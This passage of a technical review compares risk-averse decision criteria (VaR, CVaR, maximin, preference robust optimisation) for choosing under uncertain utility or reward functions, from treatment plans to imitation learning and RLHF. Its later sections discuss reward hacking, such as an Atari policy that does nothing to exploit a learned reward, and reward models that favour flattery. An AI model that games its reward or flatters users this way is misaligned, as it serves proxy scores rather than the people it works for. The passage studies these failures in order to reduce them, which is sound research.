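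Moving a share of the probability from one utility function to another changes an option's average score by at most that share times the range of the scores. VaR has no such bound. A tiny error can change it by the whole gap between two neighbouring scores if the probability of falling short is close to the permitted limit, while a larger error elsewhere may not change it at all.

Jumps like this occur when the prior has a few distinct types of patient. With a normal distribution the change is gradual, though it grows quickly towards the extremes. If the true probability of falling below the stated level is 11% instead of 10%, the VaR is too high by about 0.06 standard deviations. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the VaR is too high by about 0.27.

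Averaging is also sensitive to small errors in the prior when an improbable utility function has very large values. Multiplying the fourth function's scores by 20 gave plan C the highest average, 92.5 against 87 for A. If that function's probability is 4% instead of 5%, the averages become 84 for C and 86 for A, so averaging selects A instead. The percentile criterion at 90% selects plan B in both cases.

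### Estimating the tail from a sample

When an adviser samples 2,000 utility functions, all of them help estimate an option's average score, but only 20 help estimate how bad the worst 1% is. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 0.2 for the average, 0.8 for the 99% VaR and 1.0 for the 99% CVaR.

The adviser can make this sampling error very small by having a computer draw more functions from the specified prior. More draws don't reduce the error in the prior itself, because they add no information beyond the data from the 51 women to whom it was fitted.

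Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, tested how often sampling error leads to the wrong choice. They simulated a choice between two actions whose rewards had unusually heavy tails. The second action's rewards were the first's plus a fixed bonus, so it was always better. The simulated decision maker saw 1,000 sampled rewards for each action and picked the one with the higher estimated VaR, or in another version the higher CVaR, using the worst 10% of rewards. The heavier the tails, the more often VaR identified the better action when CVaR did not. VaR has this advantage because CVaR depends on the few most extreme samples. The advantage probably matters less for utilities on a scale from 0 to 100, which cannot be so extreme.

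The adviser can also put a confidence bound on a VaR without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. Sort the n sampled scores from lowest to highest. Each sampled score has a probability of at least 1 − c of being at or below the true VaR at level c. The k-th lowest score is above the true VaR only if fewer than k samples are at or below it, which happens with probability at most

P(N ≤ k − 1), where N ~ Binomial(n, 1 − c).

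The adviser takes the largest k for which this is no more than 5%. The true VaR is then at least the k-th lowest score, with 95% confidence.

For 2,000 samples and the VaR at 99%, N averages 20. The probability that N is 12 or less is about 3.8%, and the probability that it is 13 or less is about 6.5%, so k is 13. The adviser should therefore quote the 13th lowest score as the guaranteed level, not the 20th. The same reasoning applied to the upper tail of N makes the 29th lowest score an upper bound.

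With too few samples, there may be no valid bound. Even the lowest score is a valid bound only if cⁿ is 5% or less, which takes at least 29 samples for the VaR at 90%, 59 at 95% and 299 at 99%. With 51 patients, the second-lowest score is a valid bound at 90%, but no score gives a bound at 95% with the same confidence.

The bound also assumes that the adviser chose the plan before looking at the sample. An adviser who estimates three VaRs and picks the highest will tend to pick a plan whose estimate is too high by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% among the three plans. With 2,000 samples and the VaR at 99%, the adviser would then quote each plan's 11th lowest score.

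### Choosing without probabilities

An adviser who doesn't trust any prior can use the *maximin criterion*, which requires only the list of possible utility functions. The adviser chooses the option whose worst score under those functions is highest. The worst scores are 10 for plan A, 0 for B and 45 for C, so the adviser chooses C.

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

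| Patient's utility function | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 35 | 50 |
| Second | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Third | 42 | 0 | 12 |
| Fourth | 35 | 45 | 0 |
| Largest | 42 | 45 | 50 |

It selects plan A. An adviser who recommends A can promise that no other available plan would have been more than 42 points better for the patient, whichever function is right.

Maximin needs a common scale with comparable levels, as the percentile criterion does, while minimax regret needs comparable units, as averaging does.

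Both rules depend heavily on which functions are on the list. Suppose the adviser adds a fifth function with a probability of one in a million, under which plan C scores 5 and the other two score 9. Plan A then has the highest worst score, 9, so maximin switches to it. An adviser who avoids probabilities therefore still has to judge which functions are too unlikely to include.

The usual complaint about maximin is that it is far too cautious because, like CVaR, it ignores how good an option's higher scores are. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, since a car might hit them. This objection is weaker when the list of utility functions is short and each one is a serious possibility.

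Minimax regret is less cautious, but its choice between two plans can depend on what other plans are available. Suppose the adviser adds the plan that scores 100 under the fourth function and 0 under the others. Nobody would choose it, and adding it left the ranking by average regret unchanged. But the largest regrets of A, B and C are now 90, 100 and 55, so minimax regret switches from A to C. The adviser already knew what A and C were worth to a patient with the fourth function, and the new plan changes neither value, though a defender could say it shows how much that patient might have gained.

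### Preference robust optimisation

The possible utility functions don't have to be a short list. Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage, in *Decision making under uncertainty when preference information is incomplete* (2015), start with every function that fits a person's answers and a few general assumptions, such as that more money is never worse. They then choose the option d that solves

max over d of [ min over u in U of EU(d, u) ],

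where U is the set of functions that remain. This is maximin with a set that shrinks as the person answers more questions, and researchers call it *preference robust optimisation*.

In the treatment example, an answer that rules out the fourth function raises the worst scores to 20 for A, 62 for B and 50 for C, so the choice moves from C to B. A second answer that also rules out the third function raises A's worst score to 80, and the choice moves to A. The highest worst score cannot fall when the set of functions shrinks, so this adviser has no reason to refuse a free question, unlike one who uses the percentile criterion.

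Most of this work concerns amounts of money. Researchers give the smallest amount a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1 under every function, which assumes Boutilier's condition that all the functions share the same best and worst outcomes.

The set can be enormous at first, so the choice of questions matters. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) ask each question where the possible utilities are furthest apart. Suppose an investor's outcomes run from 0 to 1, and the utility function never gets steeper as the amount rises and has a slope of at most 10. The utility of 0.1 could then be anything from 0.1 to 1, the widest range for any amount. The investor therefore chooses between 0.1 for certain and a gamble with a 55% chance of 1 and otherwise 0. Since 0.55 is the midpoint of the range, either answer cuts the range in half.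 Asking about a randomly chosen amount such as 0.7, whose utility must lie between 0.7 and 1, would reveal much less.

Chen and colleagues prove that the set eventually shrinks to the true function, but the guarantee is very weak. With a maximum slope of 10, it takes about 4,400 questions to ensure that every remaining function is within 0.1 of the true one.

Their simulations were more encouraging. An automated adviser invested in five funds and cash, using market data from 2020 to 2023, and could ask one question every four weeks. With no answers, the root-mean-square difference between the portfolio's weekly return and that of the portfolio best suited to the investor's true utility function was 2.4 percentage points. The difference fell to about 1.0 point after 11 answers and 0.6 after 44. When the adviser asked about random amounts instead, the corresponding figures were 1.9 and 1.2.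 These results support the method of choosing questions, but they don't test maximin, because the adviser picked portfolios by maximising a single utility function from the middle of the set.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, optimise against the worst function and drop the assumptions about slope and curvature. Their program approximates the utility function with straight segments, so each answer cuts away part of the region of possible segment heights. It chooses questions whose cuts pass near the centre of that region and across its longest direction. They tested it on a simulated investor who seeks risk over losses and avoids it over gains.

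| Questions answered | Widest range of possible utilities | Largest error of the central function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.191 |
| 30 | 0.592 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.054 |

After ten questions, at least one amount could still have almost any utility between 0 and 1, but the function at the centre of the set of possible functions was already within 0.2 of the true utility at every point measured. An adviser who guards against the worst function in the set would ignore how accurate that estimate is.

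Zhang and colleagues therefore add a setting that limits how far the worst function may depart from the central one. At the setting's highest value, the rule is ordinary maximin, and lower values make the rule less cautious. However, the true function may now lie outside the limits, in which case the guarantee fails.

They tested this on ten financial indices, choosing each month's portfolio from the previous 24 months of data. Investors can't buy some of these indices, such as Treasury yields, directly. After 50 questions, two simulated investors with the same mixed attitude to risk ended up with close to the wealth that their true utility functions would have produced, whatever the setting. For a third, who was averse to risk throughout, full maximin produced wealth noticeably further from that benchmark than the less cautious settings did.

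All the investors in these tests answered without mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that a wrong answer can exclude the true function, and no later answer can restore it. If a patient with the fourth utility function gave one such answer, maximin would recommend plan B, which is worth 0 to them. With a prior that allowed for errors, the answer would only have lowered that function's probability.

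People may also make choices that no utility function can explain, because they distort probabilities. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) extend the method to such people. Each member of their set combines a function for the value of gains and losses with functions for how the person weighs probabilities. This makes the model more realistic but leaves more to determine through questions.

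### Sets of priors

An adviser who has some confidence in the prior would waste information by using maximin. The alternative is to judge each option by its worst average, VaR or CVaR over a set of priors. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known derivation of the worst-average rule from axioms in 1989.

A simple set, common in robust statistics, gives the original prior a weight of 1 − ε and lets the remaining ε fall on the utility functions in any way at all. An option's worst average is then

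(1 − ε) × average + ε × worst score.

This is averaging when ε is 0 and maximin when ε is 1. For the treatment plans, it gives 77.5 − 67.5ε for A, 61.3 − 61.3ε for B and 49.75 − 4.75ε for C. Plan A is best until ε reaches about 44%, and C is best after that. With the worst VaR at 90%, the choice switches at a much smaller ε. Plan B keeps its 62 only while 0.05 × (1 − ε) + ε is at most 0.10, so C replaces B when ε passes about 5.3%.

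CVaR is already the lowest average over a set of priors, so taking its worst value amounts to using a larger set. CVaR can lead an adviser to turn down free information, so an adviser who judges options by their worst average may do the same.

The simple set keeps the original list of utility functions. Ruan and colleagues let the functions themselves shift as well, in their study of Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards. Their set contains every distribution within a *Wasserstein distance* θ of a reference distribution. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the reward functions to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the worst average over this set is

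average under the reference distribution − θ × ‖x‖,

where x lists how much discounted time the policy spends on each action in each state, and ‖x‖ measures the size of that list in a way that depends on how one measures distance between reward functions.

For a treatment, x would list the probabilities of the medical outcomes. With ordinary straight-line distance, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It equals 1 for a treatment with one certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes. Suppose the first treatment averages 70, the second averages 69, and θ is 4. Their worst averages are then 66 and 67, so the second is better. It depends less on the utility of any single outcome, which the prior might be badly wrong about.

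But if the adviser measures the distance between two utility functions by the largest difference in any one outcome's utility, then ‖x‖ is the sum of the probabilities, which is 1 for every treatment. The penalty is the same for all of them, so the adviser chooses the same treatment as with ordinary averaging. How the adviser measures distance can therefore determine whether this kind of caution has any effect.

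For the percentile criterion, Ruan and colleagues prove that guarding against errors in the distribution has the same effect as raising the confidence level. Their proof requires a reference distribution that is normal or has a similar elliptical shape, and a distance that accounts for its spread. Even a small θ can raise the level substantially. With a normal distribution, a θ of about 0.01 standard deviations raises a 90% requirement to 95%. The worst distribution in the set lowers the scores of the 5% of functions just above the threshold by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, which is an average of only 0.01 across the whole distribution. In this case an adviser who distrusts the prior could ask for a higher confidence level.

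Ruan and colleagues also combine the two rules by maximising a weighted sum of the worst average and the worst VaR. The formulas don't determine how large the set should be, so the adviser must still choose its size. For the three treatment plans, this choice hardly matters under averaging, because any ε up to 44% leads to plan A. But under the percentile criterion at 90%, the adviser would have to know whether ε is nearer 5% or 6%.

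## Experiments with learned reward functions

An adviser may never find out which utility function was the patient's, so it is hard to check afterwards whether plan A or plan B would have been better. Machine learning allows more direct tests. A program infers a probability distribution over a person's possible reward functions from their demonstrations of a task or comparisons of several attempts, then uses the distribution to choose a policy. Researchers can choose the true reward function themselves, hide it from the program, and measure how much true reward the policy chosen by each criterion earns. Many experiments instead score a policy only under the distribution used to choose it, which is a much weaker test.

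### Bounding the loss from a learned policy

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) estimates how badly a policy learned from demonstrations might perform, measured by its regret under the demonstrator's reward function. Since that function is unknown, the method draws many candidate reward functions from the learned distribution, calculates the policy's regret under each, and takes a high percentile, with an order-statistic correction for the limited number of draws. Brown and colleagues later used this kind of VaR for losses to choose questions in ActiveVaR.

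Demonstrations don't reveal the scale of a reward function, so Brown and Niekum chose a common scale for convenience. They wrote each function as a weighted sum of features, such as the type of terrain, and required the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. Some later experiments required the squares of the weights to add up to 1 instead. That would make the scores about 1.4 times as large for a function that splits its weight equally between two features, but wouldn't change them for a function that puts all its weight on one.

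The main test used 200 random grids of 81 squares, each with its own hidden reward function. Regret in these grids can't exceed 10. The table shows how far, on average, each bound exceeded the true regret for policies learned by an existing method.

| Demonstrations | VaR bound at 95% | VaR bound at 99% | Older theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.8 |
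| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.5 |

The true regret was within the 95% bound in 98% of cases and within the 99% bound in all of them. The comparison with the older bound, which Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2008, is less impressive than it looks, because a guarantee that regret is below 50 is useless when regret can't exceed 10. The program also had an advantage, because the hidden reward functions came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior. In another test, where the demonstrator moved at random a fifth of the time, the bounds were often too low when the program treated the demonstrations as more reliable than they were.

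Brown and Niekum also ranked three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving. One policy avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. Their VaR bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked them correctly. Their worst-case bounds, which allowed for any reward function however unlikely, were 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11. These ranked the safe policy last because its lane use differed most from the demonstrator's. This is good evidence against ignoring probabilities, but it doesn't favour VaR over average regret, which also uses them.

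### Learning from comparisons

These methods were slow because the program had to solve the task again for every candidate reward function. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoided this by learning from comparisons, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tested the approach more fully on Atari video games. The program receives 12 recorded games and a label for the better game in each of the 66 possible pairs. It judges a candidate function by adding up the rewards the function assigns in each recording and applying the standard model of noisy choice. A laptop generated 100,000 candidates in about five minutes, whereas the older method would have needed over ten hours for a single candidate.

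The program had no access to the game's score, so the score provides an independent test. The next table evaluates several finished policies by the learned distribution and by their true scores.

| Game | Policy | Average | VaR at 95% | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best of four partly trained policies | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
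| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward function | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, averaging selects the policy of doing nothing. A player who does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps, so this policy would look excellent if the learned reward function wrongly gave a small reward for each step. Researchers call exploiting such errors *reward hacking*. The percentile criterion avoids it here and selects a policy that plays well.

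In Breakout, the percentile criterion selects the policy that scores 41 over the one that scores 401. The best recording had scored only 32, so none of the recordings showed a player reaching the top layers of bricks, and they left open the possibility that hitting those bricks was bad.

The researchers then added two ranked recordings, one of the strong Breakout policy and one of doing nothing. The strong policy's average rose to 606.8 and its VaR to 289.1, while doing nothing fell below zero on both measures. Both criteria then selected the strong policy, so two well-chosen comparisons resolved their disagreement. This seems better than guessing which criterion to trust.

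The same experiments provide some evidence that averaging reward functions works better than relying on the single most probable one. Policies trained on the mean reward function had higher true scores in three of five games and slightly lower scores in the other two. In the racing game Enduro, they scored 488, against 135 for policies trained on the most probable function. However, the comparisons were based on the true game scores, so they contained no mistakes, unlike most people's answers.

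### Optimising the average and the tail together

Earlier work had mostly used VaR to evaluate finished policies. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown and colleagues used a linear program to maximise their weighted sum of the average and CVaR, with weight w on the average.

Brown and colleagues' first experiment concerns a machine that ages through four states. In each state, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the distribution of its cost has a longer tail as the machine gets older. They sampled 2,000 cost functions from a prior and set the confidence level at 99%, so a policy's CVaR was its average performance under the 20 functions where it did worst.

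The averaging policy, with w = 1, never replaces parts. The pure CVaR policy, with w = 0, always replaces them in the fourth state and does so with some probability in the second and third. Randomising helps for the same reason as it does in Nguyen and colleagues' ten-state machine.

Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little average reward greatly improved CVaR, as one would expect when costs have long tails. Suppose doing nothing has an exponentially distributed cost with a mean of 10, and replacing parts has a normally distributed cost with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 1. Over the worst 1% of cases, doing nothing costs about 56 on average and replacing parts about 18. Replacing parts therefore raises the average cost by 5 but improves CVaR by about 38. If the tail were shorter, the same caution would improve CVaR much less, so the favourable tradeoff depends mainly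 on the prior that the researchers chose.

They also scored the policies under the same distribution they had used to optimise them. If they used the same 2,000 functions for both steps, as seems likely, the reported CVaR is probably a little too favourable, because the program can fit a policy to peculiarities of the 20 functions in the tail that a fresh sample would not share.

### Absolute and relative caution

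In the second experiment, a robot has to cross a grid of white and red squares to reach an exit. It sees one demonstration, which suggests that red squares are worse than white ones but doesn't show how much worse. The demonstration doesn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest route to the exit crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the learned distribution and used CVaR at 95%.

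The averaging policy takes a shortcut through red. Whether a cautious policy does too depends on how the method defines a bad result. With w = 0, applying CVaR to the robot's own total reward produces a policy that still crosses one red square, while applying it to the robot's total minus the demonstrator's produces one that avoids red completely.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the short route crosses two white squares and one red square, and the long route crosses six white squares. The demonstrator started from a different square and crossed five white squares. There are two possible reward functions.

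| Cost of each square | Short route | Long route | Demonstrator | Short minus demonstrator | Long minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 10, red 12 | −32 | −60 | −50 | 18 | −10 |
| White 1, red 20 | −22 | −6 | −5 | −17 | −1 |
| Worst result | −32 | −60 | | −17 | −10 |

A robot that is cautious about its own total takes the short route, which scores −32 against −60 for the long one. If it is instead cautious about its result relative to the demonstrator's, it takes the long route, which scores −10 against −17 for the short one. If white squares carry a large penalty, the demonstrator incurred it too, so most of it cancels out in the comparison. The penalty for red doesn't cancel, because the demonstrator never entered a red square. Relative caution is therefore sensible if the demonstrator had a good reason to avoid red, but less so if there was no red square on the way.

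Brown and colleagues compared their policies with those from two earlier methods. A maximum-entropy method matched the demonstrator's visits to each type of square but otherwise acted as randomly as possible. Its policy sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit. A worst-case method penalised the largest departure from the demonstrator's behaviour. Its policy avoided red squares but didn't always leave promptly, because the method put so much weight on reproducing the number of visits.

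The new policies had better averages and better CVaRs than those from both earlier methods. This was almost guaranteed, because the linear program maximises a combination of those two quantities under the distribution used for scoring, while the earlier methods maximise something else. Brown and colleagues scored the policies this way to avoid committing to one true reward function, but the results can't show which policy the demonstrator would have preferred.

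Once the program had a distribution over reward functions, it took about two minutes on a laptop to solve a grid of 3,600 squares, so slow computation was not the reason the tasks were small. Brown and colleagues cite two hours for a method that applies CVaR to chance outcomes, with known rewards, in a grid of similar size.

### Learning by trial and error

The linear program needs a finite list of situations and known probabilities for the results of each action. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their algorithm runs its current policy, scores the runs under every candidate reward function, and finds the functions that give the worst tail of scores. It then adjusts the policy to earn more reward, giving those functions extra weight. With w = 0.8, a confidence level of 95% and 20 equally likely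 functions, the function with the lowest score counts six times as much as each of the others.

In three tasks, Javed and colleagues specified the prior themselves. A cart could move left along a track, a robot could cross a grey region on the way to its goal, and a robot arm could pass through a red region. Each of these risky choices was good on average but could be bad. The priors give the following rewards per step, compared with 0 for the safe choice and ignoring the effect of any detour.

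| Risky choice | Average | Average in the tail | Better than the safe choice if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart one unit left of centre | 0.4 | −0.2 (worst 5%) | 0.33 |
| Arm in the red region | 1.4 | −2 (worst 10%) | 0.59 |
| Robot in the grey region | 5 | −500 (worst 4%) | 0.99 |

The trade-off between average and CVaR varies greatly between tasks. The cart loses 0.4 of average for every 0.2 of CVaR it gains by staying in the centre, while the robot loses 5 of average for 500 of CVaR. A value of w that works well in one task may therefore be a poor choice in another.

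The trained policies mostly changed as expected when w was lower. The cart and the robot received less reward on average but had better CVaRs, and the arm entered the red region less often. At w = 0.45, the robot still crossed part of the grey region, presumably because a longer route also reduces reward. At w = 0, the robot's average reward and CVaR were both worse than at w = 0.2. Javed and colleagues blame unstable training, since at w = 0 the program learns only from the reward functions in the tail.

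Three further tasks are more informative, because the program learned the distribution from comparisons and the researchers scored the policies by what the robots did. In the TrashBot task, a robot should collect trash in a white area and keep out of the surrounding grey area. It learned from three comparisons between runs that a person had steered. In a new version of the robot arm task, the arm learned from five comparisons, none of which involved the uncertain region. The table gives averages per episode.

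| Measure | Best-fitting reward function | Mean reward function | Weighted sum of average and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey area | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Arm: steps in the uncertain region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the third task, the Atari game Boxing, the cautious policy landed an average of 23.9 more punches than it took. None of the five other methods had an average margin above 1.7.

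In TrashBot, the mean reward function gave roughly equal weight to collecting trash and to being in the white area, so the robot had little reason to collect anything. But under some of the candidate functions, being in the white area was bad, so a policy had to collect trash to do well under those functions too.

The cautious policy collected more trash on average, which is odd because no policy can beat the averaging policy on average reward under the learned distribution if training works perfectly. So either training found a poor policy for the mean reward function, or the learned distribution misrepresented what the person wanted and caution happened to correct the mistake. With only three comparisons, the second explanation is quite plausible. Either way, the result would not show that averaging is the wrong criterion for someone with an accurate prior.

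The results also look somewhat better than they are. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported results for the values of w that performed best (0.8 and 0.3), but a user who doesn't know the true reward function couldn't choose w this way. In another table in their paper, the cautious TrashBot policy collects 9.2 pieces of trash but takes 2.0 steps in the grey area, compared with 1.2 for the mean reward function. In the arm experiment, the five comparisons didn't show whether the uncertain region was good or bad, so counting steps there as failures assumes that caution was right.

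TrashBot is also a weak test of CVaR in particular, because several other kinds of caution would probably have done equally well. The program used only 20 sampled functions at a confidence level of 95%, so the CVaR was the score under the worst function, as in maximin. Javed and colleagues got similar results after replacing CVaR with the *entropic risk measure*, which on its own ranks policies by the average of a concave function of their scores.

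All three tasks used only two or three features, which the researchers chose because they mattered. In a larger task, every candidate reward function may lack something the person cares about. Neither the average nor the CVaR can then account for it, and a high confidence level would be misleading.

### Uncertain reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Recent work makes this process more cautious about different kinds of risk, which can come from the reward function, the outcome or differences between people.

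Several methods address errors in the reward function. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of a response's uncertainty from its reward. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates the uncertainty with several reward models or by prompting a language model, and uses the estimate in training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses that differ from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning, because the reward model is less reliable on them. It derives the penalty from the largest drop in score that any reward function within a certain distance of the estimated one could cause.

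*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a general formula for replacing an uncertain reward r with a single number. In its cautious form, this is

−β × log E[exp(−r / β)],

where β is a positive constant and E is the average over the possible rewards. If the reward is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the formula gives m − σ² / (2β). With both minus signs changed to plus, uncertainty raises the number instead. The paper also describes a 2024 method by Dorka that learns the distribution of each response's reward and optimises its lower quantiles, which is the closest of these methods to the percentile criterion.

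A penalty on each response is more cautious than a threshold for the whole policy at the same confidence level, unless the errors in the rewards tend to occur together. Suppose a language model is equally likely to face two prompts, and the reward for its answer to each has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Each answer has a VaR at 90% of about 4.9. If the errors in the two rewards are independent, the average reward has a standard deviation of only 2.8, and its VaR is about 6.4.

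To test these methods, researchers need a standard other than the reward model used in training. *A Unifying Lens* describes a 2023 experiment that used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgments. As training continued, the gold model's scores diverged from those of the ordinary reward model. According to the same paper, cautious ways of combining several reward models reduce reward hacking, which fits the Beam Rider result. The Breakout result suggests that the same caution may reject responses better than any the reward model has seen.

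Other methods take the reward model as given and guard against bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the rewards from an existing reward model, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the average over the worst share of responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-reward responses more often during training so that the language model learns more from its rare failures. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses the weighted sum of average and CVaR for the cost of what image generators and similar systems produce.

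None of these four offers much protection against a mistaken reward model. If the reward model wrongly favours flattery, the lowest-scoring responses will include the honest ones, and a program that improves the worst 5% of scores will make the flattery more consistent. CVaR has the same formula here as in the machine replacement experiment, but here it averages over responses instead of reward functions.

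Differences between people are another source of risk. *DARC* (2026), which proposes a cautious way of selecting responses when people disagree, cites evidence that good average scores can hide persistent failures for some groups. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows how to apply CVaR across the people who compare the responses, so that those least satisfied with a response count most. This resembles the clinic that must give every patient the same treatment, and it needs the same comparisons between people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward both when its reward estimates disagree and when human ratings vary widely. More data could reduce the disagreement between estimates, but people may keep disagreeing however much data there is.

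Another response to such disagreement is to train several policies instead of a single cautious one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a distribution over reward functions that reflects the variety of people's judgments, then trains a separate language model for each function. People who want different things can then get different answers instead of a compromise that suits nobody. But someone still has to decide which model to give a new user, whose preferences are as uncertain as the patient's were.
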